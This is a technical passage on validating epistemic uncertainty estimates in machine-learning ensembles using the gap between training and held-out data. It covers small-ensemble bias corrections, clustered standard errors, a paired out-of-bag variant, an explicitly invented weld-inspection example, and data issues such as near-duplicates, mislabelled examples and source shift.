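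Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, simulated predictions whose errors were 25% too large for the stated uncertainty in one half of the range and 20% too small in the other. A common calibration measure detected the problem in each half but was close to zero for the whole range. An overall gap of zero can likewise combine a positive gap for one class with a negative gap for another, so it is worth computing the gap for each class as well.

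The aleatoric term belongs in the report because missing knowledge can raise it too. *Site-of-Metabolism Prediction with Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a model that predicts which atoms of a molecule the body's enzymes will act on. When the training data contained no relevant examples for halogen atoms, the mean epistemic uncertainty for these atoms rose from 0.01 to 0.2. The mean aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.04 to 0.6, although the labels were no noisier than before. The epistemic term accounted for only about a quarter of the combined increase.

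The test error helps to interpret low disagreement. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares two methods on 4,096 training examples with noisy labels. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example had a disagreement of 0.30 and a test error of 0.27. A random forest had a disagreement of 0.014 and a test error of 0.154. Noisy labels raise the forest's error without making its trees disagree, so its low disagreement is not a fault.

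Adding out-of-distribution data as a third group shows whether the uncertainty estimate can rise at all. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* recommends creating such data as a sanity check. The usual summary is the AUC for distinguishing out-of-distribution from held-out examples by their uncertainty. *probly* (2026) averages this AUC over three runs and treats mildly and strongly different data separately. The AUC for held-out against training examples is also worth computing, but will usually be much closer to 0.5.

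### Correcting for a small ensemble

If the variance formula divides by the number of ensemble members $M$, the result is on average $(M-1)/M$ of the variance in a very large ensemble of the same kind. Five members give 80% of it and ten give 90%. If every data split is scored with the same number of members, this bias shrinks the gap between splits but doesn't change the ratio. Scoring the training split with five members and the held-out split with ten would produce a held-out-to-training ratio of 1.125 even if their uncertainty were equal. Dividing by $M-1$ instead removes the bias.

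The mutual-information score is also too low in small ensembles, but no fixed factor corrects it. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the jackknife, which recalculates the score with each member left out in turn. With $\bar p_{-i}$ for the average prediction without member $i$, the corrected score is

$$I_{\text{corrected}}=M\,H(\bar p)-\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(\bar p_{-i})-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i).$$

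The correction needs no further predictions, but it is approximate and can overshoot for a single input. For the three models that gave a photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of showing a cat, it raises the score from 0.354 to 0.512 bits. This brings the total uncertainty to 1.158 bits, above the maximum of 1 bit for two classes. The correction is therefore better suited to averages over many examples than to individual scores.

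Even with the correction, the score cannot properly measure disagreement among more classes than there are ensemble members. Christensen and colleagues show that it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. Three members choosing among ten classes can reach at most 1.58 bits, compared with 3.32 for ten members. They also prove, for two classes, that the aleatoric term must be larger than the epistemic term when a finite ensemble is very confident. A low epistemic share on confidently classified training examples is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic.

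Someone with ten trained networks can test how much the number of ensemble members matters by computing the average score over all 252 possible ensembles of five. Wimmer and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found the results quite robust, except in some particularly noisy settings, such as training on 1% of the data.

Separating two sources of spread, such as random seeds and dropout, can create a bias in the opposite direction. If each network makes $n$ dropout passes and the variance between passes is 0.05, the variance between the networks' average predictions includes $0.05/n$ from dropout. With five passes, dropout adds 0.01 to the apparent effect of the seeds, and this amount has to be subtracted. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) applies the same correction to climate models with five simulations each.

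None of these corrections adds uncertainty that the method leaves out. Jiménez and colleagues compared ensembles with a reference distribution, which they built by drawing new training sets from a known source and training several models on each. Both an ordinary ensemble of ten models and bootstrapped ensembles underestimated the reference variance.

### Standard errors

If all examples were independent and there were only one ensemble to consider, the standard error of the gap would be

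$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{train}}^2}{n_{\text{train}}}+\frac{s_{\text{held}}^2}{n_{\text{held}}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in a split and $n$ is the number of examples. Resampling examples with replacement, separately within each split, gives nearly the same answer and also works for medians, percentiles and ratios.

Related examples, such as several photographs of one animal or several questions about one document, contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If each group has $m$ examples and the scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times its value for independent examples. With twenty photographs per animal and a correlation of 0.4, the standard error is about 2.9 times as large as it would be for independent photographs. This is realistic: *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for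 comparing language models, cites cases where the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one. Resampling whole groups corrects for this, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does so by keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that can be used instead of resampling.

All the scores from one ensemble also share its peculiarities. A lucky set of starting weights might bring the members unusually close together on the training split, and scoring more examples would not reveal this. Suppose five ensembles each score 10,000 examples. The standard deviation between examples is 0.1, and the ensembles' overall levels have a standard deviation of 0.004. The standard error of the mean score is then

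$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.004^2}{5}}\approx 0.0020.$$

Treating the 50,000 scores as independent would give about 0.00045, less than a quarter of the correct value.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes a way to resample data in which every value belongs to both a row and a column. Here, the examples can be the rows and the ensembles the columns. Owen resamples rows and columns separately and keeps the values where the selected rows and columns meet. In a dataset of over 100 million film ratings, resampling individual ratings instead would understate the part of the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. No resampling method is exact for such data, but Owen's tends to overestimate the variance slightly when the table is large. With only five ensembles, however, resampling them recovers just four fifths of the variance between them,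 so the interval can be too narrow.

With few ensembles, a simpler calculation is safer. Computing the gap separately for each ensemble cancels any effect that raises the scores on both splits equally. The standard deviation of these gaps, divided by the square root of the number of ensembles, is the standard error due to training runs. Averaging each example's score over the ensembles and then resampling the examples gives the standard error due to examples. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors.

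An estimate of the variation between ensembles can't replace an estimate of the variation from the choice of examples, or vice versa. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested a model three times with different seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points out of 100. It warns against using these figures to compare models, because they leave out the larger source of uncertainty, which is the choice of test items. In a check with tens of thousands of examples, the variation between ensembles may be larger instead.

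How the data is split also matters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random starting weights caused much less variation in test performance than changing which examples were in the training and test sets. If there is enough compute to retrain, each run should therefore use a new random split as well as new seeds. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, also recommend checking how far results depend on the dataset, the seeds and retraining. If retraining takes too much compute, dividing ten existing networks into two ensembles of five gives at least a rough idea of the variation.

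### Significance and size

With enough examples, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose each split has a million independent examples, with a mean score of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A gap of 0.0005 between the means would be 3.5 standard errors from zero, but the ratio of the means would be only 1.01. A trivial difference in how the two files were prepared could cause such a gap.

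Choosing the smallest gap that matters in advance prevents a tiny but detectable gap from counting as a clear pass. If that threshold is 0.002 and the 95% interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0008, the gap is real but negligible. An interval from −0.001 to 0.001 is also good evidence that there is no gap large enough to matter. An interval from −0.004 to 0.012 supports no conclusion. More examples or more training runs would narrow it, depending on which contributes more to the standard error. People often report this last case as "no gap", even though the data don't rule out a gap large enough to matter.

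For a stricter test, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of independent, bounded scores can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. Young uses it to test whether epistemic uncertainty falls with more data. Applied to the train–test check with two classes, where the mutual-information score is between 0 and 1 bit, it gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n_{\text{train}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n_{\text{held}}}}.$$

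With 10,000 examples in each split and an error probability $\alpha$ of 5%, the margin is 0.027 bits. A held-out mean that exceeds the training mean by more than this is very hard to attribute to the choice of examples. The check has low sensitivity because many real gaps are smaller than the margin. The margin also applies only to the ensemble being tested.

### A paired version for bootstrapped ensembles

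In a bootstrapped ensemble, each training example can serve as its own control, because about 37% of the members did not train on it. The paired gap is the variance among those members minus the variance among the members that did train on the example, averaged over all training examples. It uses no held-out examples, so differences between the training and held-out splits cannot affect it.

Suppose six of ten members were trained on a photograph and assign its class probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, with a variance of 0.00008. The other four, which were not trained on it, assign 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.0467. The paired gap for this photograph is about 0.047. Dividing by the group size minus one is essential because the groups differ in size. Dividing by the group size would make the variance 25% too low on average for four members but only 17% too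 low for six, and would therefore shrink the gap.

The method adapts the out-of-bag error, a standard tool for random forests that *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) traces to work by Leo Breiman in 1996. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that this error is calculated by predicting each training example using only the trees whose samples left it out. The estimate is often as accurate as one from cross-validation, which requires training many more models. The paired version uses spread instead of error, and compares the spread among members that trained on an example with the spread among those that didn't. It seems to have no standard source.

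The nearest published design is in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), which measures how much a network's success on an example depends on having trained on it. The study trains many networks on random subsets of the data, so that each example is in the training data of some networks but not others. Estimating the effect with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 networks in total this way, compared with on the order of five million when removing one example at a time from a set of 50,000.

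Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because variation in difficulty between examples no longer adds noise to the difference between the two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how this can help on a coding test of 164 problems. Comparing two models problem by problem, and averaging each model's results over repeated answers, reduces the standard error from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

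Computing a variance requires at least two members in each group. With ten members, about 7% of training examples have fewer than two members that did not train on them. With twenty, the share falls to about 0.1%. Leaving these examples out causes no bias, since chance alone decides which they are. Training each member on a smaller sample also helps, because more members are then left untrained on each example. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) describes an ensemble in which each member trains on a random 25% of the molecules, so on average three quarters of the members did not train on a given molecule. With 50%, the two groups would be equal in size on average, but each member would learn from only half the data.

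The paired version does not work with an ensemble built with the continuous random weights that Jain and Bates use. They chose these weights over ordinary bootstrapping because every member then trains on every example to some extent, so no example has a group of members that did not train on it. A single dropout or evidential network has no such group either.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory trains networks to recognise cracks in X-ray images of welds. The numbers here are made up. The laboratory has 40,000 training images and 5,000 held-out images, with five images of each weld and no weld in both splits. It trains four ensembles of five networks, which differ only in their random seeds. The score is the variance of the predicted probability of a crack, divided by $M-1$. Before scoring, the laboratory decides to ignore any gap below 0.002.

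For one training image, the five networks of the first ensemble give probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. The mean is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0001. For one held-out image, they give 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.065. The laboratory repeats this for all images and adds some images from another factory's scanner. Averaged over the four ensembles, the results are:

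| | Training | Held-out | Other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean epistemic variance | 0.0020 | 0.0120 | 0.0400 |
| Median | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0150 |
| 95th percentile | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.160 |
| 99th percentile | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Mean aleatoric variance | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Label disagreement | 0.4% | 4.9% | 14% |
| Error | 0.5% | 6.0% | 17% |

The gap is 0.010 and the ratio is 6. The held-out scores have a standard deviation of 0.035, which would give their mean a standard error of 0.0005 if the 5,000 images were independent. But scores for images of the same weld have a correlation of 0.5, so the variance of the mean is three times as large and the standard error is 0.00086. The training split is so much larger and less variable that it adds almost nothing to the standard error of the gap.

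The four ensembles have gaps of 0.0088, 0.0112, 0.0096 and 0.0104. Their standard deviation is 0.0010, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.0005. The combined standard error is 0.0010, twice what the laboratory would have found by treating one ensemble's images as independent. With only four runs, a cautious 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. The interval is about 0.007 to 0.013, well above the threshold of 0.002. In the null test, two random halves of the held-out welds differ by 0.0011, which is less than that comparison's standard error of 0.0017.

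The size of the gap is also plausible. With a training error of 0.5%, two networks can disagree on at most 1% of the training images, and they disagree on 0.4%. With a held-out error of 6%, networks that differ only in their seeds should disagree on about 4.6% to 6% of the held-out images, and they disagree on 4.9%. The estimate therefore passes the check. However, the large difference between the mean and the median shows that a minority of images produces most of the gap, so the laboratory should look at the highest-scoring held-out images before relying on the estimate.

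### What each outcome suggests

A result close to zero on both splits is the hardest to interpret, because either a sound estimate or a collapsed one can produce it. Model size also matters. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. In the larger models, both kinds of uncertainty were lower and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20%, but accuracy and detection of unfamiliar classes improved. Low scores alone are therefore not a fault in a large model, and the error rate and the out-of-distribution group are better guides.

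If the gap is unexpectedly large or reversed, the inputs themselves may differ between the two splits. One way to check is to measure the gap again with an ensemble trained on neither split. If this ensemble has a similar gap, training on the examples did not cause the original one.

| Outcome | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap of about the expected size | Training on an example brings the models' predictions closer together there, as it should | Accept the estimate provisionally, and test whether high uncertainty goes with large errors |
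| No gap, both means near zero | A very large training set or a simple model; members that all converge to the same predictions; averaging within each member | Compare held-out error with label disagreement, score out-of-distribution data, and retrain on a few thousand examples |
| No gap, both means high | Members that have not fitted the training labels; dropout or random image distortions that dominate the spread; an evidential network whose score reflects label noise | Check the training error, then measure the spread from each source of randomness separately |
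| Reversed gap | Swapped files or different preprocessing; harder or noisier training examples; wrong labels in a bootstrapped ensemble; larger target values under dropout | Repeat the scoring, inspect the training examples with the highest scores, and score both splits with an ensemble trained on neither |
| Gap far above the prediction | Memorised labels; splits from different sources; a pretrained backbone that has already seen the training split; a ratio inflated by a training mean near zero | Judge the held-out mean and label disagreement instead of the ratio, and score both splits with an ensemble trained on neither |

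## Features of the data that hide, reverse or inflate the gap

The train–test check assumes that training causes the whole difference in average epistemic uncertainty between the two splits. This is correct only if the splits are otherwise alike, and in real datasets they often aren't. Other differences between the splits can make the gap negative for a sound estimate, or large and positive for a useless one.

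### Different mixes of easy and hard cases

Suppose a sound estimate gives these mean scores for easy and hard cases:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.055 |
| Held-out | 0.02 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.033 |

Uncertainty is higher on held-out data than on training data in both groups, but 0.022 lower overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen when a hospital collects extra scans of rare diseases for training but keeps the clinic's original mix of cases in the held-out split.

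Reweighting fixes the problem by giving each group the same share in both splits. If half the cases in each split are hard, the held-out mean becomes 0.085 and the gap 0.030. If a tenth are hard, the training mean becomes 0.019 and the gap 0.014. The two gaps differ because hard cases have a larger gap than easy ones, so a researcher should state which mix the calculation uses.

A difference in the mix of easy and hard cases can also produce a false pass. Suppose training has no effect on epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.01 for easy cases and 0.10 for hard ones in both splits. If a tenth of the training cases and half of the held-out cases are hard, the mean uncertainties are 0.019 and 0.055, a ratio of 2.9.

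Comparing the share of each class or site reveals some of these differences, but the data often has no label for difficulty. Grouping examples by the tested model's own loss or uncertainty does not work, because training lowers both. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) describes a better method, which scores each example with other models trained on data from the same source, as well as the tested one, and uses their scores to correct for difficulty.

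The same correction works for uncertainty. In the example above, an ensemble trained on neither split should give an uncertainty of about 0.02 for easy cases and 0.15 for hard cases in both splits. Its means would be 0.085 on the training split and 0.033 on the held-out split. Subtracting these from the original means leaves −0.030 and 0, so the corrected gap is 0.030. This equals the reweighted gap for the training mix, but the correction doesn't require anyone to decide which cases are hard.

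For a fine-tuned model, the reference can be the version before fine-tuning. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) subtracts that version's loss from the loss of a fine-tuned image generator. The difference stays close to zero for unseen images but shifts downwards for training images, and the membership inference attack's success rate reaches 98.6%. The paper measures loss rather than epistemic uncertainty, but the logic of the correction is the same.

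The mix can also vary within an example. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and an image's uncertainty is often the mean over its pixels. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) warn in *VALUES* that the number of object pixels can strongly affect this mean. Suppose object pixels score 0.05 and background pixels 0.001 in both splits. If objects fill 10% of a training image and 20% of a held-out one, the means are 0.0059 and 0.0108. The held-out mean is 1.8 times the training mean only because objects fill more of the image. Averaging object and background pixels separately removes this difference.

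### Near-duplicates across the splits

When a held-out photograph is almost identical to a training photograph, the model's uncertainty on it is about as low as on the training split. If a share $d$ of the held-out examples are near-duplicates like this, the gap shrinks to $1-d$ times the size it would have without them.

In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) measured the share of test images that have duplicates in the training set for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after judging 20 in a row to be different. Of the 10,000 test images in each collection, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Including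 duplicates within the test set, the shares were 3.3% and 10%. A standard network misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets.

The number of near-duplicates depends on how they are defined. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applies a stricter standard to CIFAR-10 and finds about 800, or 8% of the test set. Leaving them out would lower a typical network's accuracy only from 93% to 92.4%.

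At these rates, duplicates would shrink the gap by 3% to 9%, too little to explain a missing gap. The problem is more serious with video. If frames are split at random and 80% of the held-out frames have a near-copy in the training split, only a fifth of the gap remains. Keeping all frames of one recording in the same split prevents this.

Deleting every held-out image that resembles a training image can overcorrect and inflate the gap, because the held-out split then lacks the kinds of image that the source produces most often, while the training split still has them. Removing copies before splitting the collection treats both splits equally.

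A network may also have seen some of the examples during pretraining. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that ImageNet, a large image collection often used for pretraining, contains 1.41% of CIFAR-10's training images and 1.37% of its test images. Because the rates are almost equal, this overlap should barely affect the gap.

### Mislabelled training examples

A wrong label contradicts what a network learns from similar images with correct labels. The network can therefore stay uncertain about the mislabeled image even after training on it, much as an unexpected failure raised the variance of the Beta belief earlier.

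Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 20% of the labels. The networks learned each correctly labelled image at about the same time. They learned each wrong label later and at different times from one another, so in the meantime they disagreed about those images. The disagreement fades once every network has memorised every label, so it may remain if training stops early.

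Skin-lesion photographs show a similar pattern. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictive entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled moles but stayed high for moles mislabelled as another lesion. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) reports that the uncertainty of an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout was very effective at finding wrong labels in several datasets. Both papers use total uncertainty, so they do not show how much of the effect is epistemic.

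Wrong labels affect the two splits differently, because the score of a held-out example does not depend on its own label. Suppose 5% of training examples have wrong labels and score 0.3 bits, while the rest score 0.01. The training mean is then 0.0245 bits. If the held-out mean is 0.02, the check fails, although the correctly labelled training examples alone would give a held-out-to-training ratio of 2.

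Inspecting the highest-scoring training examples is a good way to find such labels, but rare and difficult examples also score high. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) suggests adding altered copies of the training examples, which should make the model more certain about rare examples but not about those whose labels the input cannot explain. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* instead uses the model's predictions throughout training. These mostly differ from the given label when it is wrong, but sometimes match it when the image is hard but correctly labelled.

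Leaving mislabeled examples out of the training mean is reasonable only if they are chosen without regard to the uncertainty score. Deleting the top-scoring 5% from the training split alone would create a gap for any estimate. It is fairer to have someone who cannot see the scores check the labels of a random sample of training examples, and to calculate the training mean from the correctly labeled ones.

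### Differences in processing

Random crops and colour changes usually raise the uncertainty of whichever split receives them. Suppose the mean uncertainty without these distortions is 0.002 on training data and 0.012 on held-out data, and the distortions add 0.015. Distorting only the training split changes the gap from 0.010 to −0.005, while distorting only the held-out split increases it to 0.025.

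Batch normalisation in training mode has a less predictable effect, because the effect varies with the batch. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) uses this variation to estimate uncertainty, by repeating the prediction for an input with different random batches of training data and measuring the spread. Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that this spread depends on the batch size. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the mutual-information score fell almost to zero with batches of 1,024 or 2,048, both on clothing and on unfamiliar images of digits. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, so checking it would not have revealed the fall.

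Small batches can inflate the gap. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) finds that averages over two images are much less stable than averages over 32. If someone scores a large training split in big batches and a small held-out split in small ones, the mean uncertainty on the held-out split may be higher for this reason alone.

Running the same thousand images through the code for each split tests for these faults. A deterministic ensemble should return identical scores, and a dropout network should return means that differ only by chance. Comparing two halves of the held-out split cannot reveal these faults, because both halves go through the same processing.

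### Reuse of the held-out split

Developers often use held-out data to decide when to stop training or which model to keep. This favours models that happen to do well on those examples. The ensemble members then tend to agree slightly more on the held-out examples than on new ones, which narrows the gap.

Early stopping normally has little effect on the gap. Choosing one of 100 saved versions of a model can convey at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the held-out labels, and a split of 5,000 examples has thousands of bits of labels. Fitting parameters to the held-out data has a stronger effect. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh) compares nineteen uncertainty methods, four of which need validation data to fit part of the uncertainty estimate. The worst case is a final round of training on all the data, because the held-out examples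 become training examples and the gap disappears.

Tuning a model until it passes the check inflates the gap. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the choice of dropout rate can substantially change how well the epistemic estimate behaves. If a developer tries twenty dropout rates, none of which produces a real gap, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

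Tuning on the second split and running the check on an untouched third split from the same source solves both problems. If the second and third splits are still available after training, the difference between their mean scores also shows how much the tuning mattered.

### A few extreme scores

With two classes, the mutual-information score cannot exceed 1 bit, so one example in 10,000 can change the mean by at most 0.0001 bits. The variance of a numerical prediction has no such limit. Suppose one input in 20,000 has a variance of 500, which contributes 0.025 to the true mean. A held-out split of 5,000 examples has a 22% chance of including at least one such input, and each one adds 0.1 to the split's mean. Most such splits would underestimate the true mean, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

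Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, compared the average squared error with the average predicted variance in nine published sets of predictions about molecules and materials. In four of the nine, the largest 1% to 4% of the uncertainties had a marked effect on the result. About half of another 33 datasets also had heavy-tailed variances, meaning very large values were fairly common.

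Resampling the examples does not fully protect against this, because the effect of rare extremes cannot be measured from a sample that lacks them. In Pernot's simulations, intervals that should have contained the correct value 95% of the time did so less than 80% of the time when the variances had the heaviest tails.

To find problematic datasets, Pernot uses a measure of skewness that compares the mean with the median:

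$$\beta=\frac{\text{mean}-\text{median}}{\text{mean distance from the median}}.$$

The skewness statistic is 0 for a symmetric distribution and at most 1, a value it reaches for a split in which 98% of examples score 0.001 and 2% score 0.5. Pernot suggests caution when it is above 0.6 for the predicted variances. That threshold comes from a test of calibration, so it is only a rough guide for the train–test check.

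A simple check is to remove the highest 1% of scores from each split and recalculate the gap. If the gap disappears, it depended on a few examples, although it may still be real.

A large ratio of means also does not imply that the scores separate two groups well. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compared adult intensive-care patients with newborns, whom the model had not trained on. The variance score had a higher ratio than the mutual-information score (1.71 compared with 1.61) but separated the groups less well, with an AUC of 0.778 compared with 0.802. Most variance scores were close to zero in both groups, and both groups had a long tail of high scores.

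### A held-out split from a later time or another site

Many organisations train on past data and test on data from the following year or from another hospital. The gap then combines two effects: the model did not train on the new examples, and the examples come from a different source. A second held-out split, chosen at random from the original source before training, separates them:

$$\underbrace{\text{new source}-\text{training}}_{\text{total gap}}=\underbrace{\text{original held-out}-\text{training}}_{\text{lack of exposure}}+\underbrace{\text{new source}-\text{original held-out}}_{\text{change of source}}.$$

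Suppose the mean uncertainty is 0.010 on the training split, 0.014 on held-out scans from the same hospital and 0.030 on scans from another hospital. The gap between the training split and the other hospital's scans is 0.020, but only 0.004 of it arises because the model wasn't trained on those scans. The train–test check should therefore use the same-hospital ratio of 1.4 rather than the other hospital's ratio of 3. If the other hospital had easier cases and a mean of 0.008, the gap would be −0.002, and a sound uncertainty estimate would appear to fail the check.

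Kahl and colleagues use this design for segmentation models. They train one of their models on images from a video game and test it on other images from the game and on photographs of real streets. An organisation that has already used all its original data for training can set aside a random part and retrain. With a bootstrapped ensemble, the paired version of the check avoids the problem without retraining.

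A test that ignores the model can show whether two splits come from different sources. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tries to identify training data from the inputs alone. This works better than guessing on commonly used text collections, so their splits must differ, often because of the differences in date described earlier. For the train–test check, one can train a small classifier to predict an input's split and measure its AUC on held-out inputs. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the splits differ, but one near 0.5 is less conclusive because splits that look alike on average may still differ in their unusual examples.

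A held-out split collected later from the original source is an imperfect substitute for a random split. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new CIFAR-10 test set that was meant to match the old one. Classifiers were less accurate on the new set by more than sampling error alone could explain, and near-duplicates in the old set accounted for at most one percentage point of the drop.

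### Label noise that leaks into the epistemic estimate

If one split contains more ambiguous inputs, its epistemic uncertainty may be higher even when the estimate is correct, because a probability near 50% is harder to learn than one near 0 or 100%. After about 20 labels for similar images, the variance of an estimated probability is roughly $p(1-p)/20$. Label noise alone therefore makes the variance about five times higher at $p=0.5$ (0.0125) than at $p=0.95$ (0.0024).

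Many estimates seem to respond to noise far more than this would justify. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of twelve methods, where 1 means both rank the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet because it has fewer examples of ambiguous kinds of image, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45.

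de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation does not prove a fault. If the two true uncertainties rise together, good estimates of them must do so too. They therefore shuffled a growing share of the training labels, which changes mainly the noise, and recorded whether the epistemic estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlation was only 0.015. For three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, each estimate followed changes in the other kind of uncertainty with a correlation of at least 0.90. But a correlation does not indicate the size of the change, and the epistemic estimates of the fine-tuned networks were very small throughout.

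Toure and Stephens measured how much the epistemic estimate changes with the aleatoric one. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate. For the mutual-information score, this ratio was at most 0.04 in absolute value when the whole network was Bayesian, and between 0.74 and 1.83 when only the last part was Bayesian and the rest was a frozen pretrained network. If the aleatoric mean were 50% higher on the held-out split because its images are more ambiguous, a ratio of 0.04 would raise the epistemic mean there by roughly 2%. A ratio of 1 would raise it by roughly 50%, which would produce an uncertainty ratio of 1.5 even if training had no effect.

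Noise in a prompt can have a similar effect. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) tests models that must infer a rule from examples in the prompt. Corrupting the answers in those examples raised both estimates, and the epistemic one rose more with a Laplace approximation than with variational inference. Part of this increase may be correct, since corrupted examples also make the rule harder to infer.

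Leakage in the opposite direction, from epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, hides the gap. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a function that was hard to learn in one region, where the labels had almost no noise. The networks made systematic errors there, and the ensemble treated these errors as noise, so its aleatoric estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate too low. If the held-out split contains more inputs of this kind, the missing knowledge raises the mean aleatoric estimate instead of the epistemic one, and the gap is too small.

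Matching examples by the model's own aleatoric estimate would not correct for leakage, because memorising the training labels lowers that estimate too. It is better to match them by how much human labellers agree. Several people can label a random sample of images from each split, and the researcher can then compare epistemic uncertainty between the splits for images with similar levels of agreement.

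## Other tests that catch what this one misses

Even with perfectly matched splits, passing the train–test check does not show whether an uncertainty estimate has the right scale, whether it ranks individual inputs correctly, or how it behaves far from the training data. Four other tests each cover part of this. One varies the amount of training data, another the source of the inputs, and a third the noise in the labels. The fourth compares the estimate with errors of known size.

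### More training data should lower the estimate

With exact inference and a correct model, more data from the same source lowers epistemic uncertainty on average. To check whether an estimate behaves this way, a researcher trains the same kind of model on nested subsets, each containing all the examples in the smaller ones, and computes each model's average epistemic uncertainty on one fixed held-out split. This takes more computation than the train–test check, but every average comes from the same inputs, so differences between splits cannot distort the result.

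Kendall and Gal published an early version, using Monte Carlo dropout. One network estimated the depth of every pixel in a photograph, and another classified every pixel in a street scene. The full training sets contained only 400 and 367 images, respectively.

| Share of training data | Depth: typical error | Depth: aleatoric variance | Depth: epistemic variance | Street scenes: aleatoric entropy | Street scenes: epistemic variance (thousandths) |
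|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |

The epistemic estimate fell at every step in both tasks, while the aleatoric one had no steady trend. Young cites this experiment as an example of how papers on new methods validate their estimates. But the table also shows that the estimates can have the wrong scale even when the epistemic one falls steadily. The typical depth error is a root mean square, so squaring it gives a mean squared error of about 33 with a quarter of the data and 15 with all of it. The two variances should add up to roughly the mean squared error, but their sums were only 8.2 and 3.3.

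Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023), in *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, ran the test on dropout networks that outline the liver in CT scans. They trained three networks on 32 scans, three on 6 and three on 2, and tested them on 33 scans. The epistemic estimate was significantly higher with less data (p-values far below 0.01). It sometimes highlighted the spleen or a kidney, which look similar to the liver on a scan. The aleatoric estimate also rose marginally with less data. They attribute this to the networks missing more liver lesions, which had high aleatoric uncertainty around their edges.

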